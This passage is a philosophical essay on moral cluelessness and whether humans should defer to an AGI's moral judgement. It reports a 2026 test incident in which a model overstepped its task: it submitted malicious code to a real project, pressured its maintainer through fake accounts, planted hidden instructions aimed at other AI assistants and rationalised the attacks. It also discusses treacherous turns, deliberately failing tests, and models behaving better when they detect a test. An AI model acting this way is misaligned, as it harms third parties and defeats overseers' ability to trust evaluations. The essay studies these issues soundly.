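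Kiesewetter holds that if Jill has good reason to mistrust the adviser, she still ought to give A, and the adviser should recognise this on reflection. The same goes for an adviser who knows the answer but is out of earshot. An AGI with incomprehensible reasons is in a similar position, since people can hear its conclusion but can't access its evidence. So the AGI could be right that draining the reservoirs is best, and the ministry could be right to refuse, without either making a moral mistake. This possibility is a serious gap in step 4. People who can't foresee the consequences of a decision can still make it well if they have a sensible way of acting on what they do know.

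### Lenman's argument

Jill at least knows the possible outcomes. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that for most acts nobody knows even those, because the effects continue for as long as there are people. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example of a doctor who, centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

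MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a course handout, breaks the argument into steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Acts that affect who is born have enormous consequences that nobody can trace.
2. Many morally important acts affect who is born, and a great many trivial acts do so indirectly.
3. So the consequences people can foresee are a tiny part of the consequences these acts have.
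4. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether an important act is right. They can't even tell whether Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust.
6. But people can tell that this was wrong, so consequentialism is false.

Greaves defends step 2, which may seem exaggerated, with an example in *Cluelessness*. Someone stops to help an old lady across the road. Both then travel home slightly later or earlier than they would have, and they slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds means a different sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child will do countless things the other child would not have done, and will have different descendants. Moving forty thousand people off a river plain would change who meets whom across a whole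 region.

The number of people affected by an act grows with each generation, contrary to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's suggestion that unforeseen effects fade like ripples on a pond. The good and bad effects do not cancel out either. If an act has n independent effects, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 effects, the total is on average about 80 away from zero, far more than the value of helping one person across a road.

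Greaves accepts, then, that nobody can know which of two acts will actually turn out better. But Jill didn't know that either, and she could still choose by expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If the dictator is worth −V and has probability p either way, the difference this makes to the comparison is

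p × (−V) − p × (−V) = 0

The unforeseeable effects will almost certainly determine which act turns out better, but they do not change the difference in expected value between the acts. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which tells people to give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the probability that it is red is one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower when they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs restrictions, and that medical statistics would be impossible without some version of it. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism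 and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that giving up the principle would mean giving up practical rationality altogether, so the problem would not be unique to consequentialists.

Lenman also thought that the reasons people can see become very weak beside such enormous hidden stakes. But as the MIT handout points out, a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. For a defender of expected value, the reason to save a child is as strong as the value of one life warrants, whatever else may follow. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, adds the statistical reply that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, so people have good reason to follow strategies based on them even if they can't predict how any single act will turn out.

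### When the reasons point both ways

Greaves thinks a second kind of cluelessness is harder to dismiss. In complex cluelessness, people have some reason to expect that one act will have systematically better long-run effects, some reason to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments concern different subjects and rest on different evidence, so they don't cancel out in pairs like the stories about the old lady.

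Suppose an act brings a sure gain of 1 and also has a long-run effect worth either +100 or −100. The evidence doesn't support a single probability for the good effect, only a range from 0.4 to 0.6. If p is the probability, the expected value is

1 + 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 99

This is −19 when p is 0.4 and +21 when p is 0.6. The act beats doing nothing if p is above 0.495, so the sure gain lowers the break-even point by only half a percentage point.

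Philosophers disagree about what someone with such a range may do when acting is better at some probabilities and not acting is better at others. A permissive rule allows both options, because it excludes an option only if some alternative is better at every probability in the range. A strict rule excludes an option if any alternative is better at even one probability, so it allows neither. Greaves suggests that it may be indeterminate which option is permissible, which would explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) adopts the permissive rule and argues that it conflicts with many of the rankings of causes and charities proposed by effective altruists.

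A sceptic would tell people to settle on one probability and use it. At 0.5, for instance, the act is worth exactly 1. Greaves admits that this may be the correct response, because choosing a career or setting taxes has the same structure, and most people do these things without much anguish. I find this only partly reassuring. Someone who chooses the wrong career can often change it, and the range of plausible outcomes for one life is fairly narrow. With the reservoirs, two equally careful officials could choose 0.45 and 0.55 and so value the act at −9 and +11, and neither could show the other to be wrong.

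### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Perhaps people should ignore the effects they are clueless about. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a theory of choice called bracketing. Its main example compares a donation for bed nets with one that grants a wish to a sick child. The nets are worth 10 to a child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the sick child. The outcome for future generations is worth −100 if the world runs out of resources and +50 if it doesn't. The probability of running out is 0.3 if the money goes to the wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if it goes to the nets. Counting everyone, the wish has an expected value of 6 and the nets have one between −60 and +15, so the totals don't show which donation is better. If the donor sets future generations aside, the nets are better, at 10 compared with 1 for the wish.

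The simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, considers each affected person separately and sets aside anyone for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can go badly wrong. In the following case, which adapts the paper's numbers, nobody has any idea whether the rain will come from the north or the south.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1, northern rain | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
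| Plan 1, southern rain | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Plan 2, northern rain | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Plan 2, southern rain | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Which plan is better for Ben depends on the rain, and the same is true for Chloe, so bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside. It favors plan 1 because Ana does better under that plan, even though plan 2 produces a larger total whatever the weather. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Plan 2 is clearly better for all three people taken together, so top-down bracketing favors plan 2. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version because it considers each person separately.

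Both versions can prefer option X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because each comparison sets aside different people. Someone with these preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. Kollin and colleagues answer that a sensible person compares whole plans, and first rules out any plan that involves choosing a clearly worse option along the way. They aren't confident that this is the best version of their theory, and they suspect it may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information when people obviously should. This weakness is a problem for the water ministry, because consulting an AGI is a way of gathering information.

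The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a more basic objection. When the reasons on each side are evenly balanced, a small extra reason can settle the choice. But if people can't compare the reasons at all, there is no tie for it to break. Kollin and colleagues reply that his objection assumes a particular view of how reasons combine, which is the point in dispute. They are right, but this leaves them relying mostly on the intuition that donors should buy the nets.

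Bracketing can give the ministry and an AGI opposite answers about the reservoirs. The ministry can't tell whether the plan would make people in forty years better or worse off, so it sets them aside and rejects the plan because of the clear loss to the villagers. An AGI that could tell would have no reason to set those people aside, and might approve the plan. The two could disagree even if they valued future people equally. A ministry that always bracketed would protect people whose losses it can foresee, but would reject some plans that prevent much larger losses later.

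### Possibilities missing from the list

The examples so far assume that people can at least list what might happen. In 1928, chemists working for General Motors developed the refrigerants called CFCs to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable. A careful committee could have assessed both dangers. Until 1974, no one suggested that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, so the committee couldn't have given that outcome even a low probability.

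A common way to model such unawareness is to add a "catchall" to the list of outcomes, standing for everything nobody has thought of. It is hard to decide how likely the catchall is and how good or bad it would be. Suppose the outcomes on the ministry's list are worth +20 on average and have a combined probability of 90%, leaving 10% for the catchall. If the catchall could be worth anything from −500 to +500, the plan is worth between −32 and +68, so the ministry's careful work on the other 90% hardly helps it judge the plan.

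The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who have developed a decision theory for people who are unaware of some possibilities, favour a method proposed by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. The method is to look at how surprises turned out after similar decisions in the past. A regulator of industrial chemicals has many such cases and might reasonably conclude that nasty surprises are more common than pleasant ones. But the method needs similar cases, and there are none yet of a ministry carrying out a forty-year plan designed by an AGI.

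Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the philosophers who developed bracketing, argues that unawareness leaves people with no justified view about which acts do more good overall, whether they use careful estimates or informal best guesses. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, which announces an essay contest on the argument, acknowledges that nobody has yet produced a definitive critique of it. Bracketing may not help much. A contributor to *Bracketing cluelessness*, an online discussion of the theory, warns that unawareness could also make people clueless about an act's near-term effects if the mechanisms are complicated or unfamiliar enough. I doubt that this applies to the worst immediate harms of the reservoir plan, because villagers who have lived through earlier resettlements know quite well what losing a home involves. It may well apply to the plan's effects on the region's politics.

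### When only one side is clueless

Lenman wrote about a world in which everyone was equally ignorant of the distant future, but an AGI might know more about it than humans do. If it could narrow the probability in the earlier example from between 0.4 and 0.6 to between 0.55 and 0.6, the act would be worth between 11 and 21. The act would then be clearly right for the AGI, while the ministry's range would still run from −19 to +21.

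There are limits to how far this could go. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) doubts that there is always a fact about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose you helped an old lady instead of going to the pub. Hájek thinks that if you had gone to the pub, the next coin someone tossed might have landed heads and might not have, and that nothing more is true. Even if physics is deterministic, "going to the pub" could mean arriving at any of thousands of slightly different moments, each of which would lead to different children being born.

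If Hájek is right, even a perfect forecaster often couldn't know which option has the best consequences, because there would be no fact to know. It could still know the chances, and these matter morally. Hájek imagines a psychopath who considers wiring a doomsday device to a coin toss. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he did it, because the coin might land tails, but wiring up the device would obviously be wrong. Step 1 of the argument should therefore be that an AGI knows the chances better than people do. This claim is weaker than the claim that an AGI can foresee consequences, but it is enough to produce the disagreement in the drug case.

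An AGI could also undermine the reassurance that Greaves offers in simple cases. People can ignore the hidden effects of crossing a road because those effects are as likely to be good as bad. That reasoning fails when someone who can foresee the effects chooses the act. Suppose the AGI asks a ministry clerk to post a letter on Tuesday instead of Monday and gives no reason. If a person asked, the clerk could assume that the day made no long-run difference. But the AGI may have picked Tuesday because of what follows, so the hidden effects are probably good if its goals are good and bad if its goals are bad. A clerk who puts the probability of good goals somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore faces complex cluelessness about which day to post the letter.

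The clerk could refuse all unexplained requests, but the AGI would also affect the choices people make without consulting it. The results of a human plan would depend partly on what the AGI did next, which people can't predict in detail, and on technologies it might invent. If this doubled the rate at which forecasting errors grow, a ministry that could once plan ten years ahead could plan only five. Burch-Brown's reply to Lenman would also be weaker, because patterns that had good results in a world run by people might not have good results when much more capable agents respond to what people do.

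Some longtermists, who think the far future matters most in choosing what to do today, hope an AGI would make the future easier to predict. If someone created a benevolent superintelligence that guaranteed a flourishing civilisation, the long run would be good and foreseeable. Kollin and colleagues reply that we can know an outcome would be good without knowing which acts make it more likely. Efforts to reach it could backfire, much as cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

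### What each moral theory can still judge

A ministry that accepted consequentialism could say little about the reservoir plan until it decided how far to trust the forecast. It could use rules of thumb instead. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, rely on the difference between substantive rationality, which concerns whether a choice is right, and procedural rationality, which concerns whether someone reached it sensibly. A ministry might sensibly reject every plan whose main benefits are more than thirty years away, because it has no good way of telling which of those plans would work. It would have to accept that some of them were excellent.

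Deontologists can already ask whether the villagers have consented, whether the state has told them the truth and whether it has offered fair compensation. But most deontologists think rights give way when enough is at stake. Suppose the state may move people against their will only if this saves at least 1,000 lives, and the AGI predicts that the famine will kill 100,000. If the ministry puts the plan's chance of preventing those deaths somewhere between 0.5% and 5%, the expected number of lives saved is between 500 and 5,000. The threshold is inside that range, so the deontologist is clueless too. Greaves argues more generally that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences and so inherits some of the problem. A deontologist who allowed no exceptions would avoid it, but would have to let the famine happen even if the AGI had proved its case.

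Duties against causing harm could also become much harder to keep for an agent that can foresee more of the effects of its actions. A rule against foreseeably causing anyone's death is easy for an ordinary driver to follow, because the driver cannot know which of tomorrow's accidents will happen because of today's journey. An AGI that could trace such effects might find that almost everything it did led to someone's death and saved someone else. Either the AGI would then have to do nothing, if even that were allowed, or the rule would have to cover only some of the deaths the AGI foresaw.

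One way to narrow the rule is to say that an act doesn't cause what other people later freely choose to do. The MIT handout discusses a similar move on behalf of consequentialists, but notes that the reasons for relieving a famine don't seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it. This move looks even weaker for an AGI. If it knows that evicting the villagers will provoke a riot, it can't easily deny responsibility for the riot.

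Virtue ethics seems to handle this case best. An honest minister would tell the villagers how little anyone understands of the plan, and a just one would not treat their poverty and lack of friends in the capital as reasons to choose their valley. But practical wisdom includes some grasp of what helps people. A kind official whose projects always ended in disaster would not be wise, and if the officials can't understand the plan, nobody can say whether approving it would be wise.

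It is unclear how people would judge the character of an AGI. They usually judge one another by comparing what someone does with what a decent person would have done in the same position. They can't make this comparison for an AGI, because no person has ever been in its position. Human virtues may also be hard to apply to an AGI. A doctor's humility, for example, involves remembering how often doctors are wrong, and an agent that is wrong once in a thousand cases would need either much less humility or a different kind.

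The three theories therefore differ in how much they leave people able to judge. In the reservoir case, people can assess consent, honesty and fairness about as well as they ever could, but not whether the benefits are large enough to override them. Step 4 is too strong if it means that human moral reasoning can't help with the biggest decisions, though it may be unable to settle the final comparison between benefits and these other considerations in some of them.

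### The archangel and the prole

If moral norms are compressions for limited minds, as Fly suggests, an AGI might reasonably ignore them. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare describes two figures, the archangel and the prole. The archangel has no human weaknesses, including bias in its own favour, and needs no rules. The prole can't work out what is best at all and has to rely on sound rules learned from others. Hare thought that everyone resembles both to some extent, and that people should mostly follow good rules, using the archangel's kind of thinking only to choose the rules and to settle conflicts between them.

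An AGI would be finite, and its intelligence would not guarantee that it was impartial, so we should not assume that it would be the archangel and humanity the prole. In the clinic, a rule of always giving A when the doctors can't identify the cure yields 60 per patient. An AGI that breaks the rule whenever it feels sure gets 98.9 if it is right 99.9% of the time, but −10 if it is right 90% of the time. Feeling sure is therefore not enough, and the AGI should break the rule only if it has good grounds for thinking that it is right more than about 96.4% of the time. People have often overestimated their own reliability, which is one reason for having the rules.

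Even a real archangel would have a reason to keep some rules if it lived among proles, because the proles need to know whether to trust it. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that its AGI has bad goals. If an AGI with good goals would never lie to officials, a single lie would show that this one has bad goals. But if an AGI with good goals would lie whenever lying was best for everyone, in one conversation out of twenty, and an AGI with bad goals would lie in one out of ten, then after catching one lie the ministry should raise its estimate from 10% to only about 18%. Each beneficial lie would do a little good but also make the ministry worse at noticing a dangerous system. An archangel would take this harm into account and would probably lie much less often than the immediate benefits alone would justify.

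Rules of this kind can have exceptions if everyone can see when they apply. Ambulance drivers may go through red lights, but they use sirens and flashing lights so that other drivers know to get out of the way. An AGI could similarly be allowed to depart from a rule in conditions that people had agreed on beforehand and could check for themselves. An exception that only the AGI could recognise would not help people decide whether to trust it.

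A deontologist would object that the villagers' right not to lose their homes without consent exists to protect them, not merely to guide officials who can't predict the consequences. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, however much more the surgeon knows. On this view, some rules bind an archangel as firmly as anyone else. Rules that only compensate for limited knowledge, such as keeping a fixed safety margin in a reservoir because forecasts are poor, could stop applying to an agent with better forecasts. So before exempting an AGI from a rule, people would have to know why they have it, and for many moral rules they have never agreed on the reason.

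Hare also had the archangel choose good rules for proles to live by. An AGI might be more useful to the ministry in this role than in writing forty-year plans. For example, it could propose a rule for how much water towns should hold back in a dry spring. The ministry could try the rule in fifty towns and compare them with fifty others within a few years. Nobody would need to understand how the AGI had found the rule. The ministry still couldn't test the rule's effects on the region over a century, but it could drop the rule if the towns ran out of water.

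## Whether humans should defer to an AGI's moral judgement

A ministry can try out a water rule in fifty towns, but no such trial can show whether preventing a famine in forty years justifies emptying villages now. If an AGI says it does, officials can question its reasons. Once those reasons become too long or too strange to follow, the officials have to take its word or rely on their own judgement.

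Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference favours accepting an AGI's moral judgement. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it as the view that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human ones, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. Bostrom worried that people who built today's moral convictions into such a system would make the mistakes in those convictions permanent.

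Suppose the AGI answers yes-or-no moral questions correctly 95% of the time and the ministry does so 70% of the time, with independent errors. Only the AGI is right in 28.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.30), and only the ministry is right in 3.5% (0.05 × 0.70). So when they disagree, the AGI is right about 89% of the time. Officials who find their own arguments convincing in a particular case have little reason to overrule the AGI, because they usually find their arguments convincing and are still wrong 30% of the time.

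The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that safety requires machines that are ethically better than people. Humans do terrible things to one another and to other animals, so a superintelligence that behaved only as well as its makers would amplify their failings. But Price and Vold see two difficulties. People must specify what the machines should look for, even though they disagree about it, and success might leave people living in "a well-curated moral zoo". A health service that lets an AI allocate treatment faces smaller versions of both problems, because someone has to define fairness for the AI and senior doctors lose some discretion.

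The 95% figure also needs a source, but nobody has a set of verified answers to moral questions to measure it against. The calculation assumes that the AGI reports its beliefs honestly.

### Deferring to what people would want

An AGI with excellent judgement might still impose values that no human shares. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes to prevent this by having the AI work out what people themselves would want under better conditions. In one of its examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would follow Fred's instruction without helping him. If he knew the facts, Fred would choose box B, and Yudkowsky calls this informed choice Fred's volition.

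For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together". It would act where these wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear the wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

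Yudkowsky measures the "distance" between people and their extrapolated wishes by how hard those wishes would be to explain to them. At a short distance, a person would readily agree with the wish once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance their present self could not understand the wish at all. Yudkowsky argues that the AI should require much more certainty to bring something about because of a long-distance wish than to prevent something. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can grasp today, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

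A system built this way could warn the ministry against a disastrous dam fairly easily, but it would need exceptionally strong grounds to move villagers out of their homes for reasons they could never understand. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young system would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

One difficulty is that the idealised person may have little in common with the actual one. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a mathematical game will end with an empty board. If enough knowledge and thought would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the scientist, it is unclear why the scientist's wishes should govern the hunter-gatherer's life. Conitzer's council for ants had the same problem. The extrapolated wishes of different people may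 also agree on very little beyond avoiding extinction, and the AI would then have no instructions about the river plain.

The ministry also couldn't check the extrapolation. An AGI that wanted the valley for its own purposes could report that the villagers would consent if they knew more. Yudkowsky recognises this danger in human politics, and says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, people should accept his answer. He thinks different precautions apply to AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says the proposal should be attempted only by someone extremely confident that they can align an advanced AGI with complicated targets. The proposal therefore offers a good goal for a trustworthy AGI, but it can't show the ministry that its AGI is trustworthy.

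### What is lost by acting on another's word

Even if the AGI's moral advice were always correct, some philosophers would see something wrong with simply accepting it. Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who likes eating meat and realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why.

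Hills argues that understanding why an act is wrong includes being able to explain it in your own words and to work out what follows when the details change. Eleanor's friend might object to the suffering on farms, in which case eating an animal that died in an accident could be acceptable. Eleanor can't work this out and has to ask again. Hills also holds that an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A minister who signs the order because the AGI said so might do the right thing without the act having full moral worth, and couldn't justify it to the villagers.

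The villagers could reply that they care more about their homes than about the minister's moral credit. If deferring prevented a famine, it would matter much less that a few officials lost some understanding. Deference can also be the more responsible choice, because a minister whose own farm would profit from the plan has good reason to trust somebody else's opinion about what is fair.

But this reply leaves out a practical use of understanding. Suppose rainfall in year six is twice the forecast. Officials who know why the plan was right can tell whether the reason still holds, while officials who deferred must consult the AGI again. After thirty years of deferring, nobody at the ministry may be able to notice a moral mistake. An AGI could reduce this loss of skill by teaching officials the reasons for its advice, provided that people can learn them.

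A ministry that relies on an AGI's famine forecast is trusting an expert in the ordinary way. Sarah McGrath calls it pure moral deference when the ministry agrees with the AGI about all the non-moral facts and still takes its word about what is right. McGrath is puzzled that such deference seems odd, because if there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, and asking those people should be as natural as asking a weather forecaster.

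McGrath's partial explanation is that people can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather but have no comparable way to check a supposed moral expert. They can only see whether the expert agrees with moral judgements they already trust. The ministry would have some reason to trust an AGI that agreed with it about every easy case, but deferring to the AGI makes a difference only when the two disagree.

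### Whether intelligence brings good goals

The principle of epistemic deference concerns an AGI's beliefs, but its goals determine how it acts on those beliefs. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a slightly narrower version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that merely checking them would cripple the agent.

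Armstrong argues that denying the orthogonality thesis implausibly implies that there is some goal no highly capable system could pursue, even if a society had a million years, vast resources and every incentive to build one that did. Humans already pursue an enormous range of goals, and very able scientists have included both humanitarians, such as Darwin, and people who did terrible things. Nobody expects the prospect of deaths to stop a cruise missile's trigger from detonating it, and it is hard to see why a better guidance system would change that.

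The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, not which ones people are likely to build. Armstrong says its main use for AI designers is as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. A careful developer might still produce an AGI with good goals nearly every time.

Some philosophers think reason constrains an agent's goals. Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must claim a right to freedom and well-being, because it needs them to act, and that consistency then requires it to grant others the same right. Armstrong reports that the computer scientist András Kornai takes this as a starting point for the morality of AI. However, an AGI could find its own freedom useful without claiming a right to it, and consistency would then not require it to grant that right to anyone else.

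*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) argues that a superintelligence would have to learn its final goal, because programmers can't specify every detail in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and any standard for correcting a final goal seems to be the real final goal. Petersen answers that an agent can refine a vague goal by making its beliefs and goals fit together better, much as people do when they work out what they really want from life.

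Petersen thinks this kind of reasoning can lead to ethics. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who cares about her pain on every day except future Tuesdays. To save money, she books an operation without full anaesthetic for a Tuesday. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to plot against her future self. To reason coherently, an agent must take its future selves' goals into account. Petersen thinks a superintelligence would see that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, so the same reasoning could lead it to take other agents' goals into account too.

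An agent can presumably coordinate with its future self because the two share a goal, but blurring the boundary between agents doesn't give them shared goals. Petersen acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. His argument makes an ethical superintelligence somewhat more likely than the orthogonality thesis alone would suggest, and he claims no more than that.

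### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

Moral realists sometimes expect a superintelligence to be good because it would discover the moral facts. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, has some sympathy with this, and notes that the philosopher Richard Swinburne suggested knowing everything may imply being perfectly good. The expectation depends on both moral realism and the claim that anyone who judges an act to be wrong is thereby moved to avoid it. A realist who rejects the second claim can imagine an AGI that knows every moral fact and uses the knowledge only to predict which of its actions will upset people.

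Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral facts for an AGI to discover. An AGI could still inform moral argument, for example by showing a government ministry that two of its principles conflict, or by predicting which one officials would give up after a year of reflection. An anti-realist who wants to act on the values they would have after reflection therefore has a reason to consult it. But if two people would still disagree after unlimited reflection, then on this view there is no further moral fact the AGI could use to settle their disagreement.

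Moral realism makes disagreement with an AGI more alarming, because the AGI may be right. Suppose it correctly concludes that humanity ought to die out. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that people could still reasonably resist, because what is morally best may not be what someone should do all things considered. In an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, Andrea could attend a local university and support her struggling family, or move away to the college her long-held plans depend on. Morality favours staying, but Dorsey thinks it could be appropriate for her to go.

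D'Alessandro also uses a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, in which wise and benevolent aliens who understand human history well conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams thinks people would be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to humanity, even if they could find no impartial reason for it. Someone who thinks morality is impartial will see this as prejudice. But the case for resistance doesn't depend on Williams's argument alone, because people would also have to be sure the aliens were right before giving in.

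D'Alessandro breaks that uncertainty into four parts. To rely on an AI's moral conclusion, people must believe that they chose the correct moral rules, that training instilled those rules in the AI, that the AI applies them correctly, and that it approximates them well when it can't apply them exactly. If each belief independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. If such an AI recommends human extinction, people have at least as much reason to doubt the AI as to doubt their own horror at the idea.

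### Knowing what is right and doing it

AI systems can already give a correct moral answer and act against it. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

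In the most serious run, the AI submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. It had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

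The institute then investigated whether the model had made an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that began just before the model submitted the malicious code. Models on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue in a simulation, or asked it whether an attack would cause harm and whether it was within the scope of the test.

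After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with 16 edits, it still attacked in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

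The model's belief may be less settled than that of a person who shows weakness of will, such as someone who lights a cigarette while believing that smoking is wrong for them. A direct question is about the possible harm, while a long hacking task may never mention it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of the training.

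The reasoning that did appear was often poor. Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have had the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They called this "motivated reasoning" because the errors tended to permit what the model was already doing.

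An AGI's good moral advice is therefore weak evidence about how it would run the ministry's reservoirs. Officials could still use its judgement by having a separate copy assess each proposed action and blocking any that it called harmful. In the experiments, this would have stopped many of the attacks when the summary contained enough evidence. It would have worked less well with the original summary, where the model's answers were often wrong too.

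### Reasons that nobody else can see

Suppose an AGI opens a dam at night without warning and forty people drown. It says it had a good reason that no human could understand. Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about how to judge an agent like this, because many believers hold that God permits terrible suffering for reasons beyond human comprehension.

The philosopher William Rowe described a deer dying slowly and unseen in a forest fire. He argued that no greater good seems to require this suffering, so probably none does, and that this is evidence against a perfectly good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably". Stephen Wykstra argued that failing to see a reason for the suffering is evidence that there is none only if people would be likely to see such a reason if it existed. He compared people's grasp of God's purposes to a one-month-old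 baby's grasp of its parents' purposes. Michael Bergmann's version, as Danaher summarises it, is that people have no good reason to think the goods and evils they know of are representative of all there are.

Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy objected that this would paralyse ordinary moral judgement. In Danaher's illustration, someone walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. If unknown goods might justify the child's suffering, the walker has no idea whether a rescue would do good or prevent something better. Defenders of sceptical theism reply that people can still act on the reasons they know about, as Jill does when she gives the safe drug. Their reply explains why the walker should help, but it gives no way to judge the agent who allowed the suffering.

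The same problem arises with the AGI and the dam. Suppose officials were 90% sure that its goals were good, and think that a good AGI would do such a thing in one case in 1,000 and a bad one in one case in ten. After the drownings, the probability that its goals are good should be

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 8%

Now suppose they accept that a good AGI might have unseen reasons for any act, and so would open the dam as often as a bad one. Both rates are then one in ten, and the probability stays at 90%. Opening a second or third dam wouldn't change it either, because no act counts as evidence against the agent if unseen reasons could justify any act.

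Some people propose testing an AGI in a closed environment and releasing it if it behaves well. Bostrom answers that an AGI with bad goals could behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he calls the treacherous turn. It might also deliberately fail tests to hide its abilities. Danaher points out that Bostrom and the sceptical theists both appeal to a superior mind's hidden purposes to argue that we can't infer how things are from how they seem. Someone who accepted both arguments about an AGI could learn nothing about its goals from its good or bad conduct.

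Danaher thinks this might show that the idea of a treacherous turn is absurd, since it would mean suspecting even existing AI systems of biding their time. That suspicion resembles David Hume's argument that past sunrises never prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which people rightly ignore in daily life. Alternatively, this might be a further reason for extreme caution about building an AGI. Recent evidence is a reason to take a less dramatic version of the concern seriously. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which recognise a test of their alignment generally don't attack. The researchers suspect that this partly explains why a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved better than earlier ones. A test can therefore give a misleadingly good result even if the model has no long-term plot.

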